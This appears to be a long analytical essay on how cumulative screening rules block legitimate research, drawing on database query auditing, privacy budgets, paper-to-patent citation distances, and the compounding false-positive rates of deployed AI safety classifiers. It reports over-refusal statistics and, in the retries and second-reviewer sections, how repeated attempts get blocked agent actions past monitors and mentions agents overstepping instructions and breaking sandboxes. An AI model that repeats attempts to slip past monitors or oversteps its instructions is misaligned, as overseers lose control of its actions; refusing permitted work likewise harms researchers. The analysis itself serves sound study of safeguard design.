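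This is a version of an example by Kobbi Nissim that appears in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*. In another example, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any value to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values. The user infers that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, because only then would the sum have narrowed them that far. The auditor then reports that the second and third values add up to 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two are both at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The user has narrowed all three values to one-unit ranges using one refusal and one apparently harmless answer.

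Designers of earlier auditors had overlooked this problem. In a doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) reports that an attacker could use some of those auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a way to keep refusals from leaking information. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer using only the questions and past answers, not the answer to the new question. The user has the same information, so the user could predict every refusal and learns nothing from it. One way to build such an auditor is to refuse whenever any set of values consistent with the past answers would make the new answer revealing.

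This remedy leads to more refusals. Once a user knows the total for Ana, Ben and Carla, a simulatable auditor always refuses to give their highest salary. The true answer, 60, would have been harmless, but the auditor has to allow for all three earning the same, in which case the answer would reveal every salary. If users can ask only for sums, the remedy adds no refusals, because whether a total reveals someone's salary depends on who is in the group and not on what they earn.

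An auditor could add random refusals to hide the meaningful ones, but Xiong points out that some information still leaks, and that the auditor must recognise a refused question when a user rewords it. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes working out what each refusal reveals and taking that into account in later decisions.

A research AI could leak information in the same way. Suppose it tests whether a genetic change helps a virus spread, and withholds the result only if the answer is yes. The user can then infer the answer from its silence. To avoid this, the AI would have to refuse the experiment before knowing the result. If one such experiment in 100 would give a dangerous result, refusing them all also blocks the 99 whose results might have reassured public health officials. Screening proposals can therefore block far more harmless research than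 screening results, even if both have the same aim.

### What the auditor doesn't know

An auditor also has to consider what users know from elsewhere. Suppose four people, W, X, Y and Z, each have a secret number, and the auditor has revealed that W + X + Y = 1, Y + Z = 1 and X + Z = 1. Many solutions fit if the numbers can be anything, but only one fits if users know that each number is 0 or 1, as with the answers to a yes-or-no medical question. The last two totals imply that X and Y are equal, and since the first total means they cannot both be 1, both are 0, which makes W and Z both 1.

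What an attacker already knows can greatly reduce the number of safe answers. In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied samples of confidential data that officials use to check synthetic copies. They found that an attacker who knows the range of the values can reconstruct a sample once the number of full-precision answers reaches about half the sample's size.

Checking for every such inference is also computationally hard. No efficient algorithm can audit mixed sum and maximum questions exactly unless P = NP, and auditing sums of yes-or-no values is coNP-complete. An auditor can save time by answering only when it can easily prove that an answer is safe, but it will then refuse some safe questions. These refusals are error blocks caused by limited computation.

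Outside knowledge can make an ordinary statistic revealing. Dwork imagines someone who knows only that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Turing's height from a database of average heights, even though Turing is not in it. Dwork reports a theorem that extends this to essentially any notion of privacy, so no useful database can guarantee that its users will learn nothing damaging about anyone. A research rule meant to guarantee that nobody gains the missing information for a weapon would face a similar difficulty, because its designer cannot know what information people already have.

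### Budgets that run out

Dwork's alternative is to limit how much one person's record can affect the answers. Let K be a program that gives randomised answers, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ by one person's record. K is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding Ana's record can make any outcome at most 10.5 percent more likely. Privacy losses add up over repeated questions, so after ten questions at 0.1 each, the total is 1, and her record can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. A database can therefore have a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total loss. *Budget Tracking in a Differentially Private Database System* (2019), a patent application, describes a device that adds the privacy loss from each new question to the previous total and compares the sum with the maximum.

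Adding noise to the answers makes it possible to answer many more questions. In *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis*, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. But if the noise is much smaller than √n in a database of n people, an attacker can reconstruct nearly everything from about n(log n)² random questions.

Budgets can also limit copying from copyrighted books. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) analyses a service that draws n answers from a safe language model, trained without those books, and uses a scoring program to choose which one to show the user. The service is at most n times as likely to show any given text as the safe model would be to produce it. Over m questions, the limit for the whole series of answers rises to nᵐ.

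For a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, or word fragments, the safe model's probability of producing it is about e^(−159.8). With n = 64, the limit on the probability of copying rises above 1, and so guarantees nothing, once 64ᵐ exceeds e^159.8, where m is the number of questions. This happens at the 39th question. A provider who wanted a guarantee against piecemeal copying would therefore have to stop after 38 questions in total from any users who might share answers. In the worst case, that cap would cover the whole deployment, which Vijayavallabh thinks few public services would accept.

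That cap guards against a scoring program that leaks the protected text to colluding users through its choice of answers. Without such collusion, the main danger is that a single answer will contain the passage, and the probability of that stays below 10^(−60) even after 10,000 questions. In tests with a vetted safe model, the service reproduced no protected passage nearly word for word, even with a hostile scoring program. Most of the restriction therefore comes from requiring a proof that covers the worst case.

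A budget can also be useless because it is too loose. Another method counts units per token, and its designers' settings allow 600 units for a 200-token answer. Since 159.8 units are enough to permit the passage, the guarantee excludes nothing.

### From salaries to scientific results

A cumulative constraint on research would, like the auditor, have to take account of what has already been released, because scientific results also combine. It could block little legitimate research if its target were narrow enough. Withholding one specialised recipe from a large body of knowledge is similar to protecting only Ana's salary, while trying to block every route to every weapon is more like protecting all 1,000 salaries.

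However, the figures of 980 questions and 2.5 percent do not apply to science. A database owner has a complete list of secrets from the start, while scientists can discover new dangers after publishing the results that lead to them. The auditor can also test exactly whether a set of totals reveals a salary, but no equation can determine whether three biology papers are enough to make a weapon.

Databases differ most from dangerous knowledge in what legitimate users need. A statistician who wants an average doesn't need Ana's exact salary, so the auditor can withhold it or add noise with little loss to the statistician. A doctor needs the same dose curve as a poisoner, and adding noise to it could kill patients.

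## How close does ordinary research lie to practical inventions?

The amount of legitimate science lost to a hazard-proximity rule depends on how much research lies within its radius, the number of steps the rule extends from a forbidden capability. No known study measures how far ordinary research is from weapons, but Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University's Kellogg School have measured how far research is from patents. Patents can stand in for forbidden capabilities in a first estimate.

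### Counting the steps from a paper to a patent

*The Dual Frontier* (2017) covers 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains how the study measures a paper's distance from a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. A paper cited by a distance-1 paper but not by any patent has a distance of 2, and so on.

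Suppose a computer scientist cites a mathematician's theorem in a paper on error correction, an engineer writing about radio cites that paper, and a patent cites the engineer's paper. The theorem is then at distance 3. If another patent cites the computer scientist's paper directly, the theorem's distance falls to 2, because only the shortest path counts.

Of the papers with at least one citation, 79.7 percent connect to a later patent. Among the connected papers, 10 percent are at distance 1 and 79 percent are at distances 2 to 4. If every patent were a forbidden capability, a hazard-proximity rule would block these shares:

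| Shortest distance to a patent | Share of cited papers | Total blocked at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 to 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 or more | 9% | 80% |
| No connection | 20% | never blocked |

Fields differ widely in how close their research lies to patents. Patents rarely cite mathematics directly, though mathematics has many indirect links to them. Biomedical papers are the most likely to be cited directly, and patents in computer science, nanotechnology and biomaterials rely heavily on research. A rule with a radius of 1 would therefore block a lot of molecular biology but very little mathematics. Larger radii would start to block mathematics too.

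These distances are known only in hindsight. On average, about six years separate a paper from a patent application that cites it, and indirect links usually take up to 20 years to form. A reviewer deciding on the day of a discovery has no citations to count and must predict them. A cautious reviewer would block some papers that never come near a patent, in addition to the shares in the table.

### Influential papers are blocked first

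Papers at distance 1 are 3.72 times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their field. A rule with a radius of 1 would therefore block only 8 percent of cited papers but about 24 percent of the most cited ones. If the factor of 3.72 instead compares papers at distance 1 with the average paper, the rule would block 30 percent of the most cited papers.

Fame may explain part of this pattern. Inventors and their lawyers are more likely to know about a famous paper, so they may cite it more often whether or not it helped them. But the rule would block the paper either way, and everyone who builds on it would lose it.

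Patents that cite research also tend to be more important. According to Kellogg Insight, they are 52 percent more likely than other patents to become highly cited, and their owners renew them more often. This is evidence against the sceptics described in *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024), who think valuable inventions come from applied engineering and from users. If the sceptics were right, blocking the papers closest to inventions would do industry little harm.

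### How many links would appear by chance?

Even random citations would connect nearly every paper to a patent, so a high share of connected papers does not prove that inventors need most of science. Suppose patents directly cite a random 8 percent of papers, and ten random later papers cite each paper. A paper then has eleven chances to be within two steps of a patent, because a patent may cite the paper itself or any of the ten papers that cite it. The probability of at least one such connection is 1 − 0.92¹¹, or about 60 percent. Within three steps there are 111 chances, and practically every paper is connected.

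The real network is much less connected than this. In it, 71 percent of cited papers are within four steps of a patent, and a fifth have no link to one. Some papers are too recent to be linked to a patent yet, and many have far fewer than ten citations. Researchers also mostly cite work in their own field, so a specialty that no inventor uses can remain cut off.

This clustering matters for a rule with only a few targets. If all the forbidden capabilities were in one corner of virology, most of science could be many steps away from them while virology lost a large share of its work. The average loss across all of science would then be small, and it would be a poor measure of the harm to virologists.

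### A few weapons instead of millions of patents

The 71 percent figure comes from treating 4.8 million patents as forbidden, but a realistic list of forbidden capabilities would be far shorter. How much that difference matters depends on how many patents cite a typical paper.

Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019), in *In-Text Patent Citations*, searched US patents for citations to 3.39 million articles in 244 prominent journals. They counted citations both on a patent's front page, where applicants and examiners list earlier work, and in the text that describes the invention. With duplicates removed, their totals imply about 2.4 million patent-article pairs, an average of 0.7 citing patents per article. About 90 percent of the articles have no patent citations.

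Suppose again that ten later papers cite each paper, and that the forbidden capabilities are scattered at random among the patents. The middle columns below are then rough estimates for shorter lists, and the last column repeats the measured shares:

| Radius | 48 forbidden | 4,800 forbidden | All 4.8 million (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.07% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.008% | 0.8% | between 8% and 71% |
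| 3 | 0.08% | 8% | between 8% and 71% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 54% | 71% |

At a radius of 1, shortening the list of targets reduces the loss almost proportionally, but a larger radius can cancel this gain. In this model, each extra step multiplies the number of papers within range by about ten, so adding two steps offsets making the list a hundred times shorter. A rule with 48 targets and a radius of 6 blocks as much as one with 4,800 targets and a radius of 4.

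The estimates for large radii are probably too high because papers cluster, and many paths lead back to the same ones. But a biological or nuclear weapon would draw on far more science than an average patent. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, found that patents cite three papers on average and that the median patent cites none. A capability that drew on 300 papers would have about a hundred times as many papers at distance 1 as the average patent.

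Judging from the table, a hazard-proximity rule with a short list and a radius of 1 or 2 could leave nearly all of science unrestricted, though not the fields nearest its targets. With a radius of 4 or more, even a short list might not keep the loss small.

### Did the inventor need the paper?

A patent's citation of a paper shows that the paper is relevant to the patent, but not that the invention depended on it. US law requires applicants to disclose earlier work that bears on whether their invention is new and not obvious. As Bryan and colleagues explain, applicants need not disclose the tools that helped to build the invention, the basic facts that guided it or the findings that helped its inventors avoid dead ends. Ahmadpoor and Jones relied on these citations, which appear on a patent's front page.

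Inventors describe more of what they used in the text of a patent than on its front page. For example, the inventors of a new cancer drug might write that they gave mice cancer using another scientist's method, and cite the paper that describes it. Only 24 percent of front-page citations to articles also appear in the text, and only 31 percent of in-text citations to articles also appear on the front page.

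Counting citations in the text of patents as well as on their front pages puts more research at distance 1. In the 244 journals, 8.1 percent of articles are cited on a patent's front page, and 10.1 percent are cited either there or in the text. For articles published in 2000, which had more time to be put to use, the combined share is nearly 16 percent. The 8 percent in the first table may therefore be too low for research whose uses have had time to appear.

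Other evidence suggests that many citation links are too weak to count. Arts and Melluso cite surveys in which inventors judged 50 to 70 percent of the papers cited in their patents unimportant to the invention. Similarly, in a survey of 9,000 academics, more than half of the papers they cited had only a minor influence on their work.

Weak links matter most over long distances. A paper at distance 4 reaches its patent through one patent citation and three citations between papers. If 30 to 50 percent of patent citations and half of citations between papers are important, and these chances are independent, all four links are important in only 4 to 6 percent of such chains. So a paper with a single chain to a patent is unlikely to have contributed much to it. But if 100 separate chains connect a paper to patents, the chance that at least one consists entirely of important links is at least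 about 98 percent. Removing weak links would therefore spare obscure papers more often than widely used ones.

Inventors also use science they do not cite. Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents for terms that first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". Only 22 percent of the patents cite a paper, but 96 percent use at least one such term. The 96 percent figure exaggerates how much inventors depend on particular papers, since anyone can mention polypropylene without having read the work that introduced it. A more careful test covered patents whose inventors had written the source paper or cited it before. Only 26 to 56 percent of those patents cited it.

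The links that patent citations miss are mostly to older work. The median scientific term was 46 years old when a patent used it, while the median cited paper was 9 years old. A map based on citations can therefore place a foundational result far from an invention that could not exist without it. A rule that banned research within a set distance of a weapon on such a map would allow some of the oldest and most basic steps towards that weapon. Adding the missing links would make the rule cover more basic science.

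### Several papers needed together

Even a perfect citation map would not show which papers an invention needs together. If a patent cites three papers, each is at distance 1 from it, whether the inventor needed all three or could have managed with any one of them.

The shares in the first table therefore overstate the loss under the rule Quist preferred, which withholds only key pieces, but we cannot tell from citation data by how much.

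Distance also doesn't measure how many findings a weapon builder still lacks. A paper at distance 1 from a weapon may leave a dozen other problems to solve, while a paper at distance 3 may solve the last one. A reachability rule counts the missing findings, so it could allow the first paper and block the second.

### Patents that worried security reviewers

Patents flagged for government security review are a narrower stand-in for forbidden capabilities. Seokbeom Kwon, who studies science policy at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, used them in a study published in *Science* in June 2026. Nature's *Science with military applications is cited more than civilian-only research* reports that Kwon examined 600,000 papers published between 1981 and 2005 that at least two US patents had cited. Kwon classed a paper as dual-use if the patent office had flagged one of two citing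 patents for security review by federal authorities, and 14 percent of the papers met that definition.

If the 14 percent held for all papers at distance 1, a rule that blocked every paper cited by a flagged patent would block about 1.1 percent of cited papers, compared with 8 percent if every patent were forbidden. The true figure is probably lower, because papers with only one citing patent are less likely to be cited by a flagged one.

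The size of the dual-use group depends heavily on how many reviewed patents must cite a paper for it to count. Requiring two instead of one would reduce the group from about 84,000 papers to about 1,200, because only about 0.2 percent of the papers had two citing patents that went through review.

Michael Imperiale, a biosecurity policy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Nature that the study might be "vastly overestimating" dual-use research, because nobody outside the review knows why an application was flagged. David Gillum, a biosafety researcher at Arizona State University, pointed out that US policy on dual-use research of concern covers a much narrower category. Their objections are strong if the aim is to count dangerous papers. But a broad and poorly explained flag may be realistic for estimating how much legitimate research a rule would block, since a cautious official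 could well write the rule the same way.

Kwon's figures could also be too low, because the most sensitive discoveries may never have been published. They cover only direct citations, so they measure how much research lies one step from a flagged patent but not three or four steps away.

Among papers cited by patents, the dual-use ones also had more citations than the others. This may be because widely used papers have more citing patents, and so more chances that one is flagged. Even so, science would still lose some important work if the rule covered only security-sensitive inventions rather than all inventions.

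A rule in one country would also cover less of this research over time. The share of dual-use papers that US federal agencies produced or supported fell from 41 percent in the early 1980s to 22 percent in 2005. Over roughly the same period, the share with authors at institutions outside the United States or with international funding rose from 35 to 54 percent. If the United States had blocked its own share, American science would have lost that work, but much of the rest could have continued elsewhere, and much of the risk would have remained.

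### When one field supplies another

Blocking a result because of its use in one field can also keep it from others. Arts and Melluso give the example of "oligonucleotide", the name for a short strand of DNA or RNA, which is among the scientific terms that Ionis Pharmaceuticals, Hologic and Bio-Rad reuse most in their patents. Ionis makes drugs that target RNA, Hologic makes genetic tests, and Bio-Rad makes laboratory supplies and instruments. If a rule blocked basic work on making these strands because it could help someone build a pathogen, all three companies would lose knowledge they rely on.

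Polyethylene glycol comes from polymer chemistry, but the biotechnology company Amgen uses it to stabilise protein drugs. A committee that considered only its value to chemists would have missed that use.

Knowledge also flows from inventions back to basic science, and counting the steps from papers to patents misses this. Of the terms that appear in both papers and patents, 43 percent appear first in a patent. For example, the biotechnology company Immunex first described interleukin-7, an immune-system protein, in a 1988 patent application, and 997 papers and 1,536 patents later used the term. A rule that blocked only the invention would still have cut off an early source for this research.

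These cases show that spillovers happen but not how large they are. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate their size across the US economy using changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. They attribute about one-fifth of the growth in business productivity (output beyond what added labour and capital explain) over that period to government-funded research. Much of the benefit of public research therefore reaches firms that did not carry it out. The estimate does not separate scientific fields, so it cannot show how much medicine would lose if a rule blocked part of virology, or how much engineering would lose if a rule blocked part of mathematics.

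## How fast do small error rates add up over a long line of research?

A new drug or material usually depends on a long line of earlier results. If a cumulative constraint screens each one, wrongly blocking a single result can stop all the work that would have followed. A screen that rarely errs on any one result may therefore stop most long projects, even if the rule forbids none of them.

Suppose every step of a project is harmless, and the screen blocks each step with probability p, the false-positive rate, regardless of what it did with the others. Each step then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n steps pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the screen blocks at least one step is

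1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a screen wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless steps, it stops half of all harmless projects by step 69. For at least 90 percent of harmless 1,000-step projects to finish, the screen could wrongly block only about one step in 9,500.

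The loss to science also depends on which steps are useful. If a 100-step project is worth nothing until the last step, a 1 percent error rate destroys 63 percent of the benefit. If every step is equally useful by itself, the loss is 37 percent, because the average project completes about 63 steps before it stops or finishes. If the work can continue without the blocked steps, the loss is 1 percent.

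### What published rates measure

AI developers report how often their safety classifiers intervene, but they count different things. When the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.05 percent for a newer version, which ran on live traffic without blocking anything. A different classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions.

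The last two columns apply the formula to each rate, as if the errors were independent:

| Classifier | Rate | Share of what | A block within 100 | A block within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 0.38% | conversations | 32% | 98% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | live traffic | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Code | 0.4% | harmless actions | 33% | 98% |
| Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | sessions | up to 99% | up to 100% |

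Only the Claude Code figure is strictly a false-positive rate, and that classifier detects actions such as deleting someone's files, not dangerous science. The other rates include correct blocks, and most of the traffic they cover is unrelated to weapons. If biology made up 1 percent of traffic and received all the blocks, an overall block rate of 0.05 percent would mean a 5 percent rate in biology.

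The latest figures are for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55 percent fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and 40 percent fewer in biology. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how much this helps a long project. If 0.1 percent of steps were blocked before, a 40 percent cut would lower the chance of at least one block in 100 steps from 9.5 to 5.8 percent. If 5 percent were blocked, the same cut would lower that chance only from 99 to 95 percent.

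### More results, more combinations

A stepwise screen checks each step once, but a cumulative screen also has to check how results combine. Even if it checks only pairs, 10 results make 45 pairs and 100 results make 4,950. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per pair and independent errors, a cumulative screen would block 99 percent of harmless 100-step projects. A stepwise screen with the same rate per step would block 9.5 percent.

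A screen that misreads one result will probably misjudge many of the pairs that include it, so errors about pairs are unlikely to be independent. If every error came from misreading a single result, the figure would fall back to 9.5 percent. The true figure for a given screen could lie anywhere between 9.5 percent and the figure for independent errors, and no published test of a research AI seems to measure it.

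Some deployed classifiers already check new requests together with older material. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files and search results. Something in an old file can therefore trigger a block on a new request.

### When errors cluster by subject

The formula assumes that every step faces the same risk. Suppose instead that there are ten fields of equal size, and a screen wrongly blocks 10 percent of steps in one field and none in the others. The average error rate is still 1 percent. If each 100-step project stays within one field, the screen stops nearly every project in the affected field and none elsewhere, which is 10 percent of all projects instead of 63 percent.

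Clustering the errors doesn't reduce the losses if every project needs ten steps from the tenth field and ninety from the others. The chance that a project is blocked is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, slightly more than with evenly spread errors. When fields rely on one another's knowledge, as drug makers rely on polymer chemistry, errors in the field the screen judges least accurately can therefore block work in the others.

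Deployed classifiers concentrate their blocks in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two sets of independent tests of Fable 5. In one, the model handed about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. In the other, it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. An update in August cut these interventions by about 85 percent. The classifier still has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. It also still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use subjects.

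Blocks in the safety margin are error blocks the company has chosen to accept, while blocks on dual-use subjects are rule blocks. Compounding hardly matters for rule blocks, because a project stops at the first step the rule covers. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A strict rule against work on toxins would have stopped that project at the start, however low the classifier's error rate was.

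Wording can also make errors cluster. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes a harmless task to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenoms. A filter that flags the word "toxin" would probably also flag many later steps of the same project.

### Retries and appeals

A second try helps if the screen's errors are partly random. Let c be the chance that a wrongly blocked step is blocked again on a retry. The effective error rate falls from p to p × c:

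| Chance that the retry fails too | Effective rate, starting from 1% | A final block within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100% (same error every time) | 1% | 63% |

Real classifiers fall between the extremes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusals varied between repeated runs of the same tasks, so an unchanged request may succeed on a later attempt. But Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable after a block may trigger it again if the original request is still in the conversation, though editing the message often helps.

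If human reviewers overturn 90 percent of wrongful blocks on appeal, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. But the delay grows with the length of the project. At one block per 100 steps, a 1,000-step project needs about ten appeals, and if each takes two weeks, the researchers spend about 20 weeks waiting. Approving researchers in advance can avoid some of this delay. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes programmes that give vetted biologists and security specialists a version of the model with looser safeguards.

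Retries help dangerous projects as well. In tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. At that rate, an agent that made three independent attempts at such an action would get at least one through 43 percent of the time.

### Other routes to the same result

Scientists can often reach a result in more than one way. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a single 100-step route fails 63 percent of the time. With five independent routes, all five fail about 10 percent of the time (0.634⁵).

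However, routes to the same result usually overlap. If the five routes share their first 50 steps and then separate, the chance of losing all of them rises to 40 percent, almost entirely because of blocks in the shared steps. If they all depend on a subject that the screen always blocks, the extra routes do not help.

After a refusal, switching to another company's AI may give a researcher a more independent second attempt than rewording the request. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models identical prompts about protein design and found that refusals depended strongly on the provider. Of the outright refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a shared filter rather than from each model's own judgement. A researcher blocked by one of those models may therefore do better with another provider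 than with another Anthropic model.

Legitimate projects could avoid the cumulative constraint by switching providers only if it left some providers out, and dangerous projects could then switch too. If the constraint covered all providers, their errors could be correlated, especially if they used the same classifier.

### Dead ends and detours

Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step ends the run. The formula describes this case well. If each refusal instead adds five steps, a 1 percent error rate lengthens a 100-step project to about 105 steps and a 1,000-step project to about 1,050. The extra work then grows in proportion to the length of the project.

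Blocks do much more damage if each one sends the researchers back to step 1. They must then attempt 173 steps on average to finish a 100-step project, and about 2.3 million to finish a 1,000-step project. Saving intermediate results, so that a block undoes only a short stretch of work, can help more than modestly improving the classifier.

Most refusals in Claude Code don't end the task. The agent receives the classifier's reason for refusing an action and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person, or shuts the task down if nobody is there. With a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach 20 wrongful refusals in about 5,000 harmless actions, so even this system would eventually interrupt a very long project.

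When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, it goes to a less capable model from the Opus series. By default, the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. If each request had an independent 1 percent chance of being blocked, the weaker model would answer an average of about 37 requests in a 100-request conversation, compared with one if it received only the blocked requests.

When a biology request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, the weaker Opus 5 answers it, and it can be a poor substitute on hard problems. In Anthropic's test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded on 52.6 percent and Opus 5 on 29.0 percent. The project can continue with Opus 5, but more of its steps may fail or need repeating.

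### How hard is it to prove that errors are rare?

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate genome-editing plans, but its true error rate could still be above zero. Ali and colleagues give a 95 percent upper bound of 1.03 percent. If the rate were that high and the plans were independent, the chance of refusing none of them would be (1 − 0.0103)²⁸⁸, or about 5 percent. A screen with that error rate would stop 64 percent of harmless 100-step projects, so the test does not rule out a loss that large.

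According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a screen makes no errors on N independent harmless items, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/N. Testers therefore need about 300 items without an error to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Ali and colleagues note that making no errors on 100 harmless sequences gives an upper bound of 2.95 percent.

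The necessary test grows with the length of the project it is meant to protect. To show that a screen would stop no more than 10 percent of harmless projects, testers need about 28 error-free items for every step in a project:

| Length of project | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.05% | 285 |
| 100 steps | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0105% | 28,434 |

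BioFirewall's test would thus have been about the right size for a ten-step project if its plans had been independent, but most of them were copies of one template. The testers would need plans from many researchers and fields, because adding thousands more copies with different gene names would not make the result more convincing.

A good screen can also fail a strict test by bad luck. If the limit is 0.1 percent, a screen with a true error rate of 0.05 percent has half the allowed rate, but only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 items without an error. If testers allow one error, they need about 4,700 items to establish the same limit.

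Even convincing test results for a screen can go out of date when researchers start asking new kinds of questions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested monitors that watch for such changes. They detected 91.5 percent of the changes but also raised false alarms in 5.6 percent of comparison streams where nothing had changed. If each month counted as one independent stream, a monitor would have about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Each false alarm could require retesting the screen or pausing research that depends on it.

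### Second reviewers

The simplest way to reduce wrongful blocks is to stop a step only if two reviewers both object. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless steps and their errors are independent, both will wrongly block the same step only 0.01 percent of the time. The share of harmless 100-step projects stopped at some point then falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. But this rule also misses more hazards. If each reviewer detects 90 percent of hazards, also independently, both detect only 81 percent, so the share missed rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

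Claude Code's classifier shows a similar trade-off. A fast first stage blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a second stage, which reasons about the actions the first flags, reduces this to 0.4 percent. Anthropic reports that with the second stage, the share of missed hazards rose from 6.6 to 17 percent in 52 real cases, and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17 percent figure is imprecise because the sample is small.

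A better second reviewer can prevent much of this loss. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needed little compute to send roughly 10 percent of traffic to a stronger one. Attackers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate as in an earlier system that checked everything with a single strong classifier. The comparison is rough because attackers found only five weaknesses in one system and two in the other, and the newer system used a newer model.

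Human reviewers may help less than one would hope. Before Claude Code had an automatic mode, it asked users to approve each risky action, and they accepted 93 percent of the requests. If a reviewer approved 93 percent of blocked steps without looking at them, the rate of wrongly blocked steps would fall from 1 percent to 0.07 percent, but the detection rate for dangerous steps would also fall, from 90 percent to about 6 percent.

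If every reviewer has a veto, adding reviewers makes a wrongful block more likely. Suppose an AI developer, an automated laboratory and a DNA supplier each screen every step independently, with an error rate of 1 percent. A 100-step project then has to pass 300 checks, and the chance of at least one wrongful block rises from 63 percent with one reviewer to 95 percent with three.

### Waiting for more evidence

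A sequential test collects evidence over a whole project instead of blocking it at the first suspicious step. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each step, the tester takes the probability of seeing that result if the project is dangerous, divides it by the probability of seeing the same result if the project is harmless, and multiplies the running ratio by the answer.

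Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of steps in harmless projects and 10 percent in dangerous ones. Stopping at the first flag would end 63 percent of harmless projects within 100 steps. A tester could instead track how many times more likely the results so far would be if the project were dangerous than if it were harmless. This ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 10, and each step without a flag multiplies it by about 0.91. If the tester stops a project only when the ratio reaches 100, the chance of ever stopping a harmless one is at most 1 percent, however long it runs.

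The sequential test lets dangerous projects run for longer. On average, a tester who stopped at the first flag would catch them after 10 steps, while the sequential test needs at least 32. If a dangerous project takes 20 steps to finish, its chance of escaping rises from 12 to 68 percent. This may be acceptable when the early steps do no harm, but not when the tester has to catch the first dangerous result.

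### Limiting the share of mistaken blocks

Raising the score needed to block an item also reduces wrongful blocks, but it lets more hazards through. Suppose the hazard scores of harmless items follow a bell curve, and those of hazardous items follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. A threshold that blocks 1 percent of harmless items detects 75 percent of hazards. To keep the chance of a wrongful block within 100 steps below 5 percent, the threshold can block no more than about 0.05 percent of harmless items, and it then detects only 39 percent of hazards.

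False-discovery control limits the expected share of blocks that are mistakes, for example to 10 percent, rather than the chance of making any mistake. Its effect depends on how common hazards are. If one item in 1,000 is hazardous, the screen in the example must set its threshold so high to meet the 10 percent limit that it detects only 11 percent of hazards. If half of all items are hazardous, it can detect 96 percent, but it may also block about 11 percent of the harmless ones. A long harmless project in such a field would have almost no chance of finishing.

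In BioFirewall, Ali and colleagues tried a related method that keeps the rate of needless escalations below a chosen target. With a target of 20 percent, the actual rate was 12.1 percent, but the method's detection power was 4 percentage points lower than that of a simpler threshold.

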